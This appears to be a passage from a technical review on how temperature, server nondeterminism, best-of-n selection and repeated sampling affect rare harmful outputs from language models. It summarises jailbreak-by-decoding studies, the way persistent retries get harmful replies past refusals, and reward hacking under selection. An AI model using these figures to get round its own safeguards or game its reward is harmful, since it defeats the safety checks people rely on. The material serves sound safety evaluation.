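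*Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared how many memorised training passages a model reproduces under different decoding settings. With one try per passage, greedy decoding reproduced more passages than any random method. Most of the random methods overtook it after about 3 to 20 tries, because repeated sampling reproduced new passages while greedy decoding returned the same output every time.

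Greedy decoding also doesn't always choose the most likely *kind* of answer. Suppose that at T = 1 a model complies with a request 60% of the time, split evenly among ten opening tokens, and refuses 40% of the time, always opening with "Sorry". "Sorry" is the most likely single token, so greedy decoding always refuses. Testing with greedy decoding would give a measured harm rate of zero for a query that gets a harmful reply in most samples. Lowering the temperature has a milder effect in the same direction, with compliance falling to about 18% at T = 0.5.

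In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) found that greedy tests can mislead in this way. They studied unlearning, further training meant to remove particular information from a model. Models that appeared to have forgotten the information under greedy decoding still leaked it when the researchers sampled many replies. A developer who tests a model with greedy decoding but deploys it with sampling has therefore not tested the system that users get.

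In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make a broader case against deterministic decoding. They argue that it hides rare dangerous completions from testers, and that once someone finds a request that produces one, it works reliably for everyone. The second point holds only if the decoding settings and the rest of the prompt stay fixed. It is also a weak argument for sampling, since someone facing a model that samples can ask again. But deterministic decoding does let the developer reproduce a reported failure exactly and check whether a fix has worked.

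### Temperature zero on a real server

In practice, greedy decoding often gives different replies to the same query, though in theory it should give the same one every time. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they split over Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and 8 giving "New York City".

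The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost when added to 10^20, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Computing a logit involves very many additions, so its value can also depend on their order.

A busy server processes many users' queries together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The same query can therefore produce slightly different logits, and possibly a different reply, depending on how many other people are using the service, even though no information passes between users.

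These differences are tiny, so they change a greedy reply only when the top two tokens are almost tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe whose next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499, where a small error can reverse the order. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the reply can be very different.

How often this happens depends on the model, the hardware and the numerical precision. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one query through Qwen3-8B alone and in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight gave a different reply, starting at token 58. The paper presents this as proof that it can happen, not as an estimate of how often. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In the common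 16-bit format, BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

Rounding can make a reply harmful only when the top tokens have nearly equal probabilities. If refusal has a probability of 0.97 and compliance 0.02 at the first token, a rounding error there won't make the model comply, although a near-tie later in the reply could still change its course. Suppose that a near-tie leads to a harmful reply 8 times in 1,000, the same rate at which the model wrote that Feynman was born in "New York City". A test that ran the query once would miss the problem 99.2% of the time. If 2,500 people a day sent that query to a service that supposedly has no randomness, about 20 of them would get a harmful reply.

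Engineers can remove this variation by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When He did this, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time to generate 1,000 replies from a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. For a query on the edge between refusal and compliance, the change gives the same outcome to everyone who sends exactly that query to the same system, but it doesn't make that outcome any less likely to be the harmful reply.

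## What have experiments found when decoding settings are changed?

Raising the temperature increased a model's harm rate in some experiments and hardly changed it in others. The clearest increases came at temperatures above about 0.8, near or beyond the top of the usual default range. Top-p and top-k mattered less in the experiments that varied them. All of these experiments measured harm rates of a percent or more, so they can't show how temperature affects a rate of one in a million.

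The claim that decoding settings alone can undo a model's safety training goes back to Huang, Gupta and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. They varied temperature, top-p and top-k on 11 open models, including Llama 2, and reported that the share of harmful replies rose from 0% to more than 95%. But they tried many settings on each request and kept the most harmful reply, so part of the rise came from giving each model many chances to fail. Changing one setting and asking once would probably have a much smaller effect.

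### Reasoning models

Some of the strongest recent effects come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the decoding settings of R1-7B and R1-8B, two small models that DeepSeek built from Qwen and Llama models. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged five replies to each dangerous request. As the temperature rose to 1.2, the share of requests for which all five of R1-7B's replies were safe fell from 30% to less than 20%. Changing top-p or top-k had no significant effect.

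This fall doesn't translate directly into a harm rate, because one harmful reply out of five is enough to fail a request, and some requests were much riskier than others. If every request were equally risky, a fall from 30% to 20% would mean that the share of harmful replies had risen from 21% to 28%. But R1-7B was reliably safe on some prompts and not on others. At its default settings, it gave safe replies 48.4% of the time on a set of 50 jailbreak prompts. If those prompts had been equally risky, all five replies would have been safe for only 2.7% of them, but the actual figure was 28%.

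Jiang and colleagues also used few prompts, with sets of 50 and 60 for repeated sampling. If the temperature test used one of these sets, the fall could come from as few as six or seven prompts.

Their main results don't suggest that sampling is generally less safe than greedy decoding. They tested 12 models on two sets of prompts, and in 16 of the 24 comparisons, a larger share of replies was safe under the sampling settings than under greedy decoding. The sampled runs used smaller subsets of the prompts, though, which may explain some of the difference.

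Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, trained the same two DeepSeek models to decide whether to refuse before they start reasoning. They then tested the models on StrongREJECT and on WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise harmful requests, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On WildJailbreak, the share of successful attacks rose steeply once the temperature passed 0.8. Higher top-p and top-k values also raised it, but less.

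At the default temperature of 0.6, models trained this way gave harmful replies to between 21% and 24% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 71% to 80% for the original models. Chen and colleagues varied the decoding settings only on the retrained models, so the original models might respond differently to those changes.

### Ordinary chat models

The evidence is weaker for models that answer without a long chain of thought. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They had first fine-tuned (further trained) both models on ordinary questions and answers, which made them much more likely to fulfil harmful requests. They tested the models on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark with its own judge model.

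The Llama-based models always had a higher average harm rate at a temperature of 0.7, while temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models. Even for the Llama-based models, the results of five repeated training runs overlapped between the two temperatures. In the most extreme case, copies of a model that differed only in their training seed had harm rates of 73% and 82%. A researcher who trained only one copy could easily have reached the opposite conclusion about temperature.

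Fraser and colleagues also applied min-p at 0.1 whenever they used a temperature of 0.7. Min-p removes a compliant opening when a refusal is far more likely, so their comparison can't show how temperature affects rare openings.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested a wider range of temperatures on one model, an intermediate version of Olmo-3-7B Instruct. They drew one reply to each of 436 SORRY-Bench requests and 1,200 requests from AILuminate, another public safety benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged both sets. SORRY-Bench's own judge also scored the first set, and Llama Guard 2 scored the second. The table shows the percentage of replies that each judge counted as harmful, with top-p at 0.9 throughout:

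| Temperature | SORRY-Bench, Claude Haiku | SORRY-Bench, its own judge | AILuminate, Claude Haiku | AILuminate, Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 14.1 | 4.2 |
| 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 7.5 |

By Haiku's count, temperature made no clear difference up to 1.0. The SORRY-Bench figures in that range differ by at most four replies out of 436, and Latif and colleagues got a gap of that size by running the same greedy test twice. The two runs gave 3.9% and 3.0%, and only 63% of the replies were identical. In another part of their work, two greedy runs gave opposite results on whether a training method had made a model safer. The trained model's harm rate was 3.0 points above the original model's in one run and 5.5 points below it in the other.

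The increase at 1.3 is too large to dismiss in this way. Haiku's count rose from about 15 replies to 36 on SORRY-Bench and from about 72 to 169 on AILuminate.

At a temperature of 1.0, replacing top-p with top-k at 50 or min-p at 0.1 made little difference. Haiku's harmful-reply rates on SORRY-Bench were 4.1% with top-k and 3.0% with min-p, and on AILuminate the rate was 6.4% with either. These rules treat rare compliant openings very differently, but if such an opening has a probability of one in a thousand, a test with one reply to each of 436 requests would yield, on average, less than one extra harmful reply.

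Top-p may also contribute to the sudden rise above 1.0, because it lets in more compliant openings at higher temperatures if the software applies temperature first. Latif and colleagues didn't test plain sampling at several temperatures, which would have separated the two effects.

### When the text falls apart

Above a temperature of 1.0, the judges disagree even on whether the figure rises or falls. On SORRY-Bench, Haiku's figure more than doubled between 1.0 and 1.3, while the figure from the benchmark's own judge fell by almost two-thirds. At 1.6, the benchmark's judge found no fulfilled requests, but Haiku still counted about 25 replies as harmful.

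Latif and colleagues attribute the benchmark judge's count of zero to degenerate text. This explanation is convincing because at lower temperatures that judge counted three to five times as many replies as harmful as Haiku did, so it would be odd for it to find none among 436 readable replies. Haiku may have flagged dangerous-looking fragments in text too garbled to help anyone. Unless people read the replies, we can't tell how much of the rise at 1.3 has the same cause.

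On AILuminate, the harm rate measured with Llama Guard 2, the third judge, kept rising, from 4.2% at temperature 1.3 to 7.5% at 1.6, while the rate measured with Haiku fell from 14.1% to 11.2%. A study using only one of these judges could have reported that harm peaks at 1.3, keeps rising to 1.6, or disappears, depending on the judge.

The same problem could affect the results for reasoning models. Jiang and colleagues checked Llama Guard against human labels on 272 replies and found that it agreed with them 88.2% of the time, but all of those replies were generated at a temperature of 0.6. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with a vote among four judge models. About 23% of the replies that GPT-4o-mini flagged as successful attacks were not successful according to the vote. Neither check shows how well the judge handles the less coherent text that appears at high temperatures.

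A scoring scheme can also make a broken model look safe. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) wrote 509 requests for malware and other harmful uses of code, and sorted models' replies under four labels. The safest label covers any reply in which the model is unwilling or unable to answer, so it could apply to gibberish as well as a refusal. A temperature high enough to ruin the model's output could therefore look like a safety improvement.

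### Why the same temperature has different effects

A model's starting harm rate and the difficulty of the prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. Suppose the first token decides between a refusal and a harmful reply, with no other options. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 then has very different effects, depending on how likely the harmful reply was to begin with:

| Probability of a harmful reply at T = 1 | At T = 0.6 | At T = 1.2 | Change in percentage points |
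|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.3% | +0.3 |
| 20% | 9% | 24% | +15 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 91% | 76% | −15 |

The first row shows the largest relative increase, about 300-fold, but a test with a few hundred prompts would barely detect it. The same test would easily detect the increase in the second row. If a set contains many prompts on both sides of 50%, the increases and decreases can cancel out, which might be why Fraser and colleagues saw no effect for Mistral.

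This fits the difference between the results for the reasoning models and Olmo. Under jailbreak prompts, many reasoning models have a substantial chance of either complying or refusing, so a change in temperature can noticeably change how many replies are harmful. Olmo refused most of the plain requests in its test, which would not reveal small changes in a tiny probability of complying.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that the effect of decoding settings may depend on how safe the model was before retraining and how difficult the prompts are. On StrongREJECT, the retrained Llama-based model was more robust to changes in the settings than the retrained Qwen-based one. Before retraining, the Llama-based model had given harmful replies to 32% of those requests and the Qwen-based model to 71%. On the harder WildJailbreak prompts, the two retrained models responded similarly to the changes.

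Reply length may matter too, because a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, which gives it more chances to switch from refusing to complying. Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe replies tended to be longer than safe ones. But refusals are naturally short, so this alone doesn't show that length causes harm.

Experiments that limited reasoning provide stronger evidence. When Chen and colleagues switched reasoning off in the original R1-7B, the share of harmful replies fell from 70.9% to 3.1% on StrongREJECT and from 79.6% to 24.8% on WildJailbreak. Latif and colleagues found that switching reasoning on in four Qwen3 models raised the harm rate by only 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. None of these experiments varied length and temperature together, so it remains a guess that long replies make a model more sensitive to temperature.

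### Rates too small for these tests

A percentage from a few hundred or a few thousand replies gives almost no information about much rarer harm. Latif and colleagues drew 1,636 replies at each temperature. If a higher temperature raised the harm rate from one in a million to one in a thousand on requests that the model normally refuses, they would expect to find fewer than two extra harmful replies, which is less than the difference between the study's two greedy runs. On a service with 2.5 billion messages a day, the same change across all messages would raise the expected number of harmful outputs from 2,500 to 2.5 million a day.

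We also can't apply the increase from these tests to rarer outputs. Haiku's harm rates for Olmo rose by a factor of about 2.4 between temperatures of 1.0 and 1.3. If a harmful reply depends on a single opening token with a probability of one in a million, the same temperature change makes that token about 24 times as likely. If the reply also has to stay coherent for hundreds of tokens, its probability could rise by much less or even fall.

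An experiment could settle this for a particular model, but it would need far more replies. Angell and colleagues drew 3.13 million replies from each model in their StrongREJECT experiment. If a model's harm rate were one in a million at a temperature of 1.0, a test of that size would produce about 3 harmful replies on average. If the rate rose 24-fold at 1.3, it would produce about 75.

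## When does picking the best of n outputs make rare harm more likely?

Some systems sample n replies from a model and return the one that scores highest, a method called best-of-n selection. This can make a harmful output up to n times as likely as in a single sample, or almost eliminate it, depending on how the scorer ranks harmful replies against harmless ones.

The procedure has three steps:

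1. The model draws n replies to the same query, independently and with the same decoding settings.
2. A scorer gives each reply a number. The scorer is usually a reward model, which is a language model trained on human judgements to predict which replies people would prefer.
3. The software returns the reply with the highest score and discards the rest.

Picking the best of n replies needs no further training and works with almost any model (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 review), but it requires generating n replies for each one the user sees. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta used replies chosen this way to train Llama 2 further, and that researchers use the method as a standard comparison when they study how extra computation improves answers. It also proves that, by the scorer's ranking,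 the chosen reply beats a single ordinary sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that no other way of sampling and scoring replies does much better on this kind of measure, which helps explain why such a simple method is so popular.

### At most n times as likely

Let p be the probability that one sampled reply is harmful. The software can return a harmful reply only if at least one of the n candidates is harmful, which has a probability of

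1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np.

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The ceiling of np therefore doesn't depend on the scorer, and it applies to any class of outputs or single text. Averaging over queries shows that the average harm rate is at most n times the average per-sample probability.

Suppose every query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, and a service with 2.5 billion messages a day picks the best of 16:

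| How harmful replies score | Harm rate after selection | Expected harmful outputs per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always above harmless ones | 1.6 × 10^-5 | 40,000 |
| No differently from harmless ones | 10^-6 | 2,500 |
| Always below harmless ones | 10^-96 | effectively none |

In the last row, the service returns a harmful reply only when all 16 candidates are harmful, which happens with probability p^16. The first row also applies to a user who keeps asking until one reply is harmful, since that user in effect ranks harm highest.

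Selection has less effect when the risk is concentrated in a few queries. An average harm rate of one in a million could come from one query in 100,000 having a 10% chance of a harmful reply. A scorer that always ranks harmful replies highest would raise that chance to 81%, producing about 20,400 harmful outputs a day instead of 40,000. If the rate came from one query in a million that always gets a harmful reply, every candidate for that query would be harmful, so any scorer would produce 2,500 harmful outputs a day.

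### Between the extremes

Most scorers fall somewhere between these cases. Let F be the share of the model's replies to a query that score lower than a given reply. If that reply is among the candidates, the software returns it only when the other n − 1 all score lower, which has a probability of F^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be that reply, so

new probability density = n × F^(n−1) × original density.

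This assumes continuous scores, so that ties never happen. With 16 candidates, a harmful class that starts at one in a million changes as follows:

| Share of replies that score lower than the harmful ones (F) | Factor by which their probability changes | Expected harmful outputs per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 40,000 |
| 99% | 13.8 | 34,400 |
| 95% | 7.4 | 18,500 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 8,200 |
| 83% | 1 | 2,500 |
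| 75% | 0.21 | 530 |
| 50% | 0.0005 | 1.2 |

A harmful reply has to score better than about 83% of replies before selection makes it more likely, or about 98% with 256 candidates. If the scorer gives harmful replies average scores, selection removes almost all of them.

Picking the best of n can make harmful replies more common even when the scorer ranks them low on average. Suppose a scorer puts 90% of harmful replies at the very bottom and the other 10% at the very top. If harm is rare, selection almost never picks a reply from the first group and makes one from the second about n times as likely, so the harm rate changes by a factor of about 0.1 × n. Picking the best of 2 cuts the rate to a fifth, the best of 10 leaves it unchanged, and the best of 16 raises it by 60%. A developer who tested this scorer only with n below 10 would conclude that selection makes the model safer.

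Quality also improves more slowly as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers a case where the true quality of replies follows a normal distribution. Even with a perfect scorer, the expected quality of the best reply grows only roughly as √(2 ln n). Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises it from about 1.8 standard deviations above the average to about 2.8, while the ceiling on the probability of a rare harm rises 16-fold.

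### Why the divergence is a poor guide to rare harm

Researchers usually describe how far selection moves a model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the selected replies. The density above gives it directly. Under selection, ln F averages −1/n, so the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln F is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this comes to 1.84 nats.

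Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound when the model has a finite number of possible replies. If no single reply has a probability above δ, the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ lower, so the formula is very accurate when the model could word its reply in so many ways that each is very unlikely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) showed that the formula is exact for continuous, strictly increasing score distributions where each score belongs to only one output.

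The formula can greatly overestimate the divergence when one reply is common. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs and the scorer rates one higher. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. A model that answers a dangerous request with the same stock refusal half the time would behave similarly if the scorer rated that refusal highest.

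Even when the formula is exact, it says little about rare outputs. Suppose we knew only that some procedure had moved a model by 1.84 nats, and that harmful replies originally had a probability p of one in a million. The largest new probability q that this permits is the solution of

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] = 1.84,

which is about 0.165. The divergence alone would therefore allow 16.5% of replies to be harmful, about ten thousand times the true ceiling for best-of-16.

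The divergence can be small even when some replies become far more likely, because it averages the logarithms of the changes. Making a class of replies 165,000 times as likely adds only 12 nats for each reply in that class, and those replies are only a sixth of the total. Best-of-16 reaches the same divergence by moderately changing the probabilities of all replies, never multiplying any of them by more than 16.

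Measures that give more weight to large increases in probability come closer to the true ceiling. One is the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which averages the ratio of new to old probability without taking a logarithm, then subtracts 1. Mroueh gives a bound on it of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for best-of-n, or 7.26 for n = 16. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) use χ² to limit harm, proving that q can exceed p by at most √(χ² × p(1 − p)). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also defines a measure equal to the largest ratio of new to old probability, which is at most n for best-of-n.

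| What we know about the change | Value for n = 16 | Highest harm rate it allows | Harmful outputs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 1.84 nats | 16.5% | 413 million |
| Chi-squared divergence | 7.26 | 0.27% | 6.7 million |
| Largest ratio of new to old probability | 16 | 0.0016% | 40,000 |

The difference matters because developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which raises the reward while penalising divergence from the original model. A trained model can have the same divergence as best-of-16, but only best-of-16 guarantees that the probability of harm is at most 16p. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a trained model that imitates the original until something unprecedented happens, which keeps its divergence low enough that it can then behave very differently without exceeding the limit. The paper proves that, under its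 assumptions, a limit on divergence can become a weak constraint in such novel situations. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows a related problem with reward models that occasionally give an output an enormous undeserved score. Training can then raise the average reward by making the exploits more extreme but less frequent, without increasing the divergence. According to the paper, training would more likely take a different course, and capping the reward would prevent the problem.

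The ceiling also applies only to the selection itself. If a developer trains a new model on the selected replies, as Meta did with Llama 2, imperfect imitation could change the probabilities of rare outputs by any factor. Even with perfect imitation, the increase compounds over several rounds. Five rounds of best-of-16 with the same scorer amount to picking the best of 16^5, or about a million, replies. If harmful replies always scored highest, their probability would rise from one in a million to 65%.

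### What happens with imperfect reward models

No reward model matches human judgement exactly, so picking the highest-scoring reply favours replies that the model scores too highly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. As n grows, the score keeps rising, but the true quality of the chosen reply can peak and then fall, which researchers call reward hacking.

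Khalaf and colleagues first produced the effect deliberately. They generated 60,000 replies to one summarisation prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and altered the scores so that, among the highest-scoring replies, a higher score meant lower quality. True quality rose with n and then fell. When the scores were wrong for only the top 5% of replies, a softer rule, which picks randomly from the n candidates but favours high scores, gave about 10% better true quality than best-of-n from around n = 50. The factor-n ceiling also applies to this softer rule, since it picks from the same n candidates. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that softer selection helps most when the reward model is poor.

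For a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. They treated the scores of a larger reward model, AlpacaRM, as true quality and trained much smaller reward models to predict its preferences, in some cases after corrupting 25% of the training labels. In some of these runs, true quality also rose and then fell. But AlpacaRM scores general human preference, so these experiments measured reward error, not harm.

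*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows that average quality can improve even as the number of bad replies grows. On 1,000 prompts taken from film reviews, increasing n from 1 to 32 improved the average true quality, but the number of unacceptable replies that the scorer rated as good rose from 104 to 210. This experiment, too, measured quality rather than danger.

Wachi and colleagues did measure harm. They studied a common arrangement in which a safety filter first removes the candidates it considers unsafe, and a reward model then picks the best of the rest. They took 714 prompts from three public sets of harmful requests and sampled 256 replies to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 did the filtering, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench test set judged whether the chosen reply was harmful. They ran the selection with two reward models on exactly the same candidates:

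| Reward model | Harmful choices, n = 1 | Harmful choices, n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

These percentages exclude cases where the filter rejected every candidate. At n = 256, only 1.6% of choices were harmful because no safe candidate had passed the filter, with both reward models. The other harmful choices were replies that outscored every safe one, in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. Among the replies that passed the filter, harmful ones were more common at the very top of Beaver's scores, while safe ones were more common at the top of Skywork's. When Beaver was used with a different safety filter, the harm rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, a smaller increase that could partly be noise.

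A simulation in the same paper shows that the highest scores matter more than the average. Wachi and colleagues gave harmful replies a much lower average score than safe ones but made their scores five times as variable. Harmful replies made up about 2% of choices at n = 1 and 99.96% at n = 8,192. When the scores were equally variable, selection had eliminated harmful choices by n = 32. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly concludes that, for problems with checkable solutions, a large spread in the scores of wrong answers can cause reward hacking.

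Wachi and colleagues also prove that if harmful replies dominate the highest scores, the chance of choosing one approaches 100% as n grows, however rare they are. But when harmful replies are rare, n must be very large. If they have a probability of one in a million and always score highest, the system needs about 3 million candidates per query to have a 95% chance of returning one. With 256 candidates, the chance is at most about one in 3,900.

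The experiment with Qwen can't confirm how selection affects harm that rare, because about one reply in eleven was already harmful at n = 1. It also relied on an automated judge, which Wachi and colleagues don't treat as ground truth. An operator could roughly estimate the effect for a particular scorer by scoring known harmful replies alongside the model's ordinary replies to the same queries, then calculating the factor as n × F^(n−1). The estimate could be badly wrong if the known examples score differently from the harmful replies the model produces by chance.

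## How fast do repeated attempts find a rare harmful output?

A query with elicitation probability q takes 1/q tries on average to produce a harmful reply, and someone who keeps sending the same query needs only one. Best-of-n selection differs because a scorer picks the reply and may pick a harmless one. In a set of different queries, the share that has produced at least one harmful reply rises quickly at first and then slowly, because the remaining queries may be thousands of times less likely to produce one on each try.

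### One query

For k independent tries at one query, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − q)^k, the same formula as for a whole day's outputs. If q is one in a thousand, the chance is 1% after 10 tries, 9.5% after 100, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after about 3,000. If q is one in a million, reaching 95% takes about 3 million tries, or five weeks at one try a second.

Persistent users can greatly increase a service's harmful outputs while barely changing its traffic. Suppose 2,500 people a day want a harmful reply to a query whose q is 1 in 1,000, on a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day and is otherwise harmless. If each person asks once, the service produces 2.5 harmful outputs a day on average. If each keeps asking until they succeed or reach 1,000 tries, about 1,580 of them succeed, and they send about 1.6 million messages in total, less than 0.1% of the traffic.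 The average harm rate per message rises from 10^-9 to 6 × 10^-7 with no change to the model.

The formula assumes that q is the same for every try, which is reasonable if each try starts a new conversation. Within one conversation, the model's earlier refusals become part of its input, which could raise or lower q. If top-p has removed every compliant opening, q is zero and more tries won't produce a harmful output.

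### Why the average rises more slowly

Suppose a test has three equally large groups of queries, with elicitation probabilities of one in ten, one in a thousand and one in 100,000. The average is about 3.4%. The last column shows what would happen if every query had that average probability:

| Tries per query | q = 0.1 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.00001 | All three groups | If all queries were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
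| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.01% | 22% | 29% |
| 100 | ~100% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% | ~100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | ~100% | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% | 100% |

The first hundred tries use up the easy group. After that, each tenfold increase in tries adds only 15 to 18 percentage points.

Real models show the same slowdown on mathematics and programming problems, where a success is a correct answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured the share of problems with at least one correct answer. For Pythia-160M, a very small open model, this share rose from 0.27% with one try to 57% with 10,000 on a set of mathematics problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, the share would have reached 57% after about 310 tries.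 For Google's Gemma-2B on programming contest problems, the share rose from 0.02% to 7.1% over the same number of tries, but would have reached 86% if the problems had been equally hard.

Brown and colleagues fit most of these curves with a power law, in which one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another. The fit was poor in some cases, most obviously on a set of formal proofs. No Pythia model solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 tries at each.

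The power law is puzzling at first, because on any single problem the chance that every try has failed shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved the puzzle using Brown and colleagues' mathematics data and earlier results from attacks on commercial and open models with 159 harmful requests. Failure did shrink exponentially on each problem and each request. The averages over many of them followed

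−ln(average success) ≈ A × k^(−c)

for some constants A and c. When success is close to 100%, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of queries with no success yet.

After k tries, a query whose per-try success probability q is well above 1/k has almost certainly produced a success, and one with q well below 1/k almost certainly hasn't. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of queries with q below 1/k, and it shrinks as k^(−c) if that share does. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for large k, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent c if the density of queries near q = 0 is proportional to q^(c−1). The converse also holds under mild conditions.

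If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then c is 1, and ten times as many tries leave a tenth as many queries without a success. If c is 0.4, ten times as many tries leave 40% as many.

Llama 3 8B was an exception, with success rising faster than any power law. All 159 requests succeeded within the permitted number of tries, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the average down. The same must eventually happen with any finite list of queries whose probabilities are all above zero, because the average failure rate falls exponentially once k is much larger than 1/q for the hardest query. A power law measured up to 10,000 tries may therefore not hold at a billion.

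### Forecasting 1,000 tries from 100

If the spread of q determines the curve, an evaluator can estimate that spread from a few tries per query and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a method called SABER on this idea. (Their "best-of-N" means that any success in N tries counts, without a scorer picking one reply.)

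SABER assumes that q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its average is a/(a + b), and a smaller a puts more queries close to zero. For large N,

share of queries with a success after N tries ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × N^(−a).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The exponent a plays the same part as c above.

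Feng and colleagues use a = 0.4 and b = 4 in a simulation. Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is then about 1.69. At N = 100 the power N^(−0.4) is 0.158, so the share without a success is about 27% and the success rate is 73%. The approximation fails for very few tries, and at N = 1 it gives a negative success rate. The exact formula replaces N^(−a) with Γ(b + N)/Γ(a + b + N):

| Tries per query | Approximation | Exact formula | If every query had q = 9.1% |
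|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not valid | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 32.7% | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.2% | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.3% | 89.4% | ~100% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 95.8% | ~100% |

Reaching 99% would take about 370,000 tries per query, compared with 49 if all queries were equal.

Each failure is evidence that a query is hard. In this model, queries that have failed n times in a row have an average chance of a/(a + b + n) of succeeding on the next try. That chance is 9.1% before the first try, 0.4% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. It falls because queries with a high q tend to succeed early and leave the group, while each query's own q stays the same.

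To test the forecasts, Feng and colleagues used the same 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. They made 100 tries per request, estimated a, and scaled the observed failure rate by (100/1,000)^a to forecast success at 1,000 tries. Across the twelve combinations, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Feng and colleagues report 1.66 in the abstract but 1.25 in the introduction, and the twelve errors they list average 1.66.

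A simpler method was off by 12.04 points. It takes each request's observed success rate as its true q, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed. SABER allows for such a request having a small but nonzero q.

SABER's forecasts underestimated the risk in nine of the twelve cases and overestimated it in two. The largest miss was 6 points, with a forecast of 82.5% and a measured rate of 88.6%.

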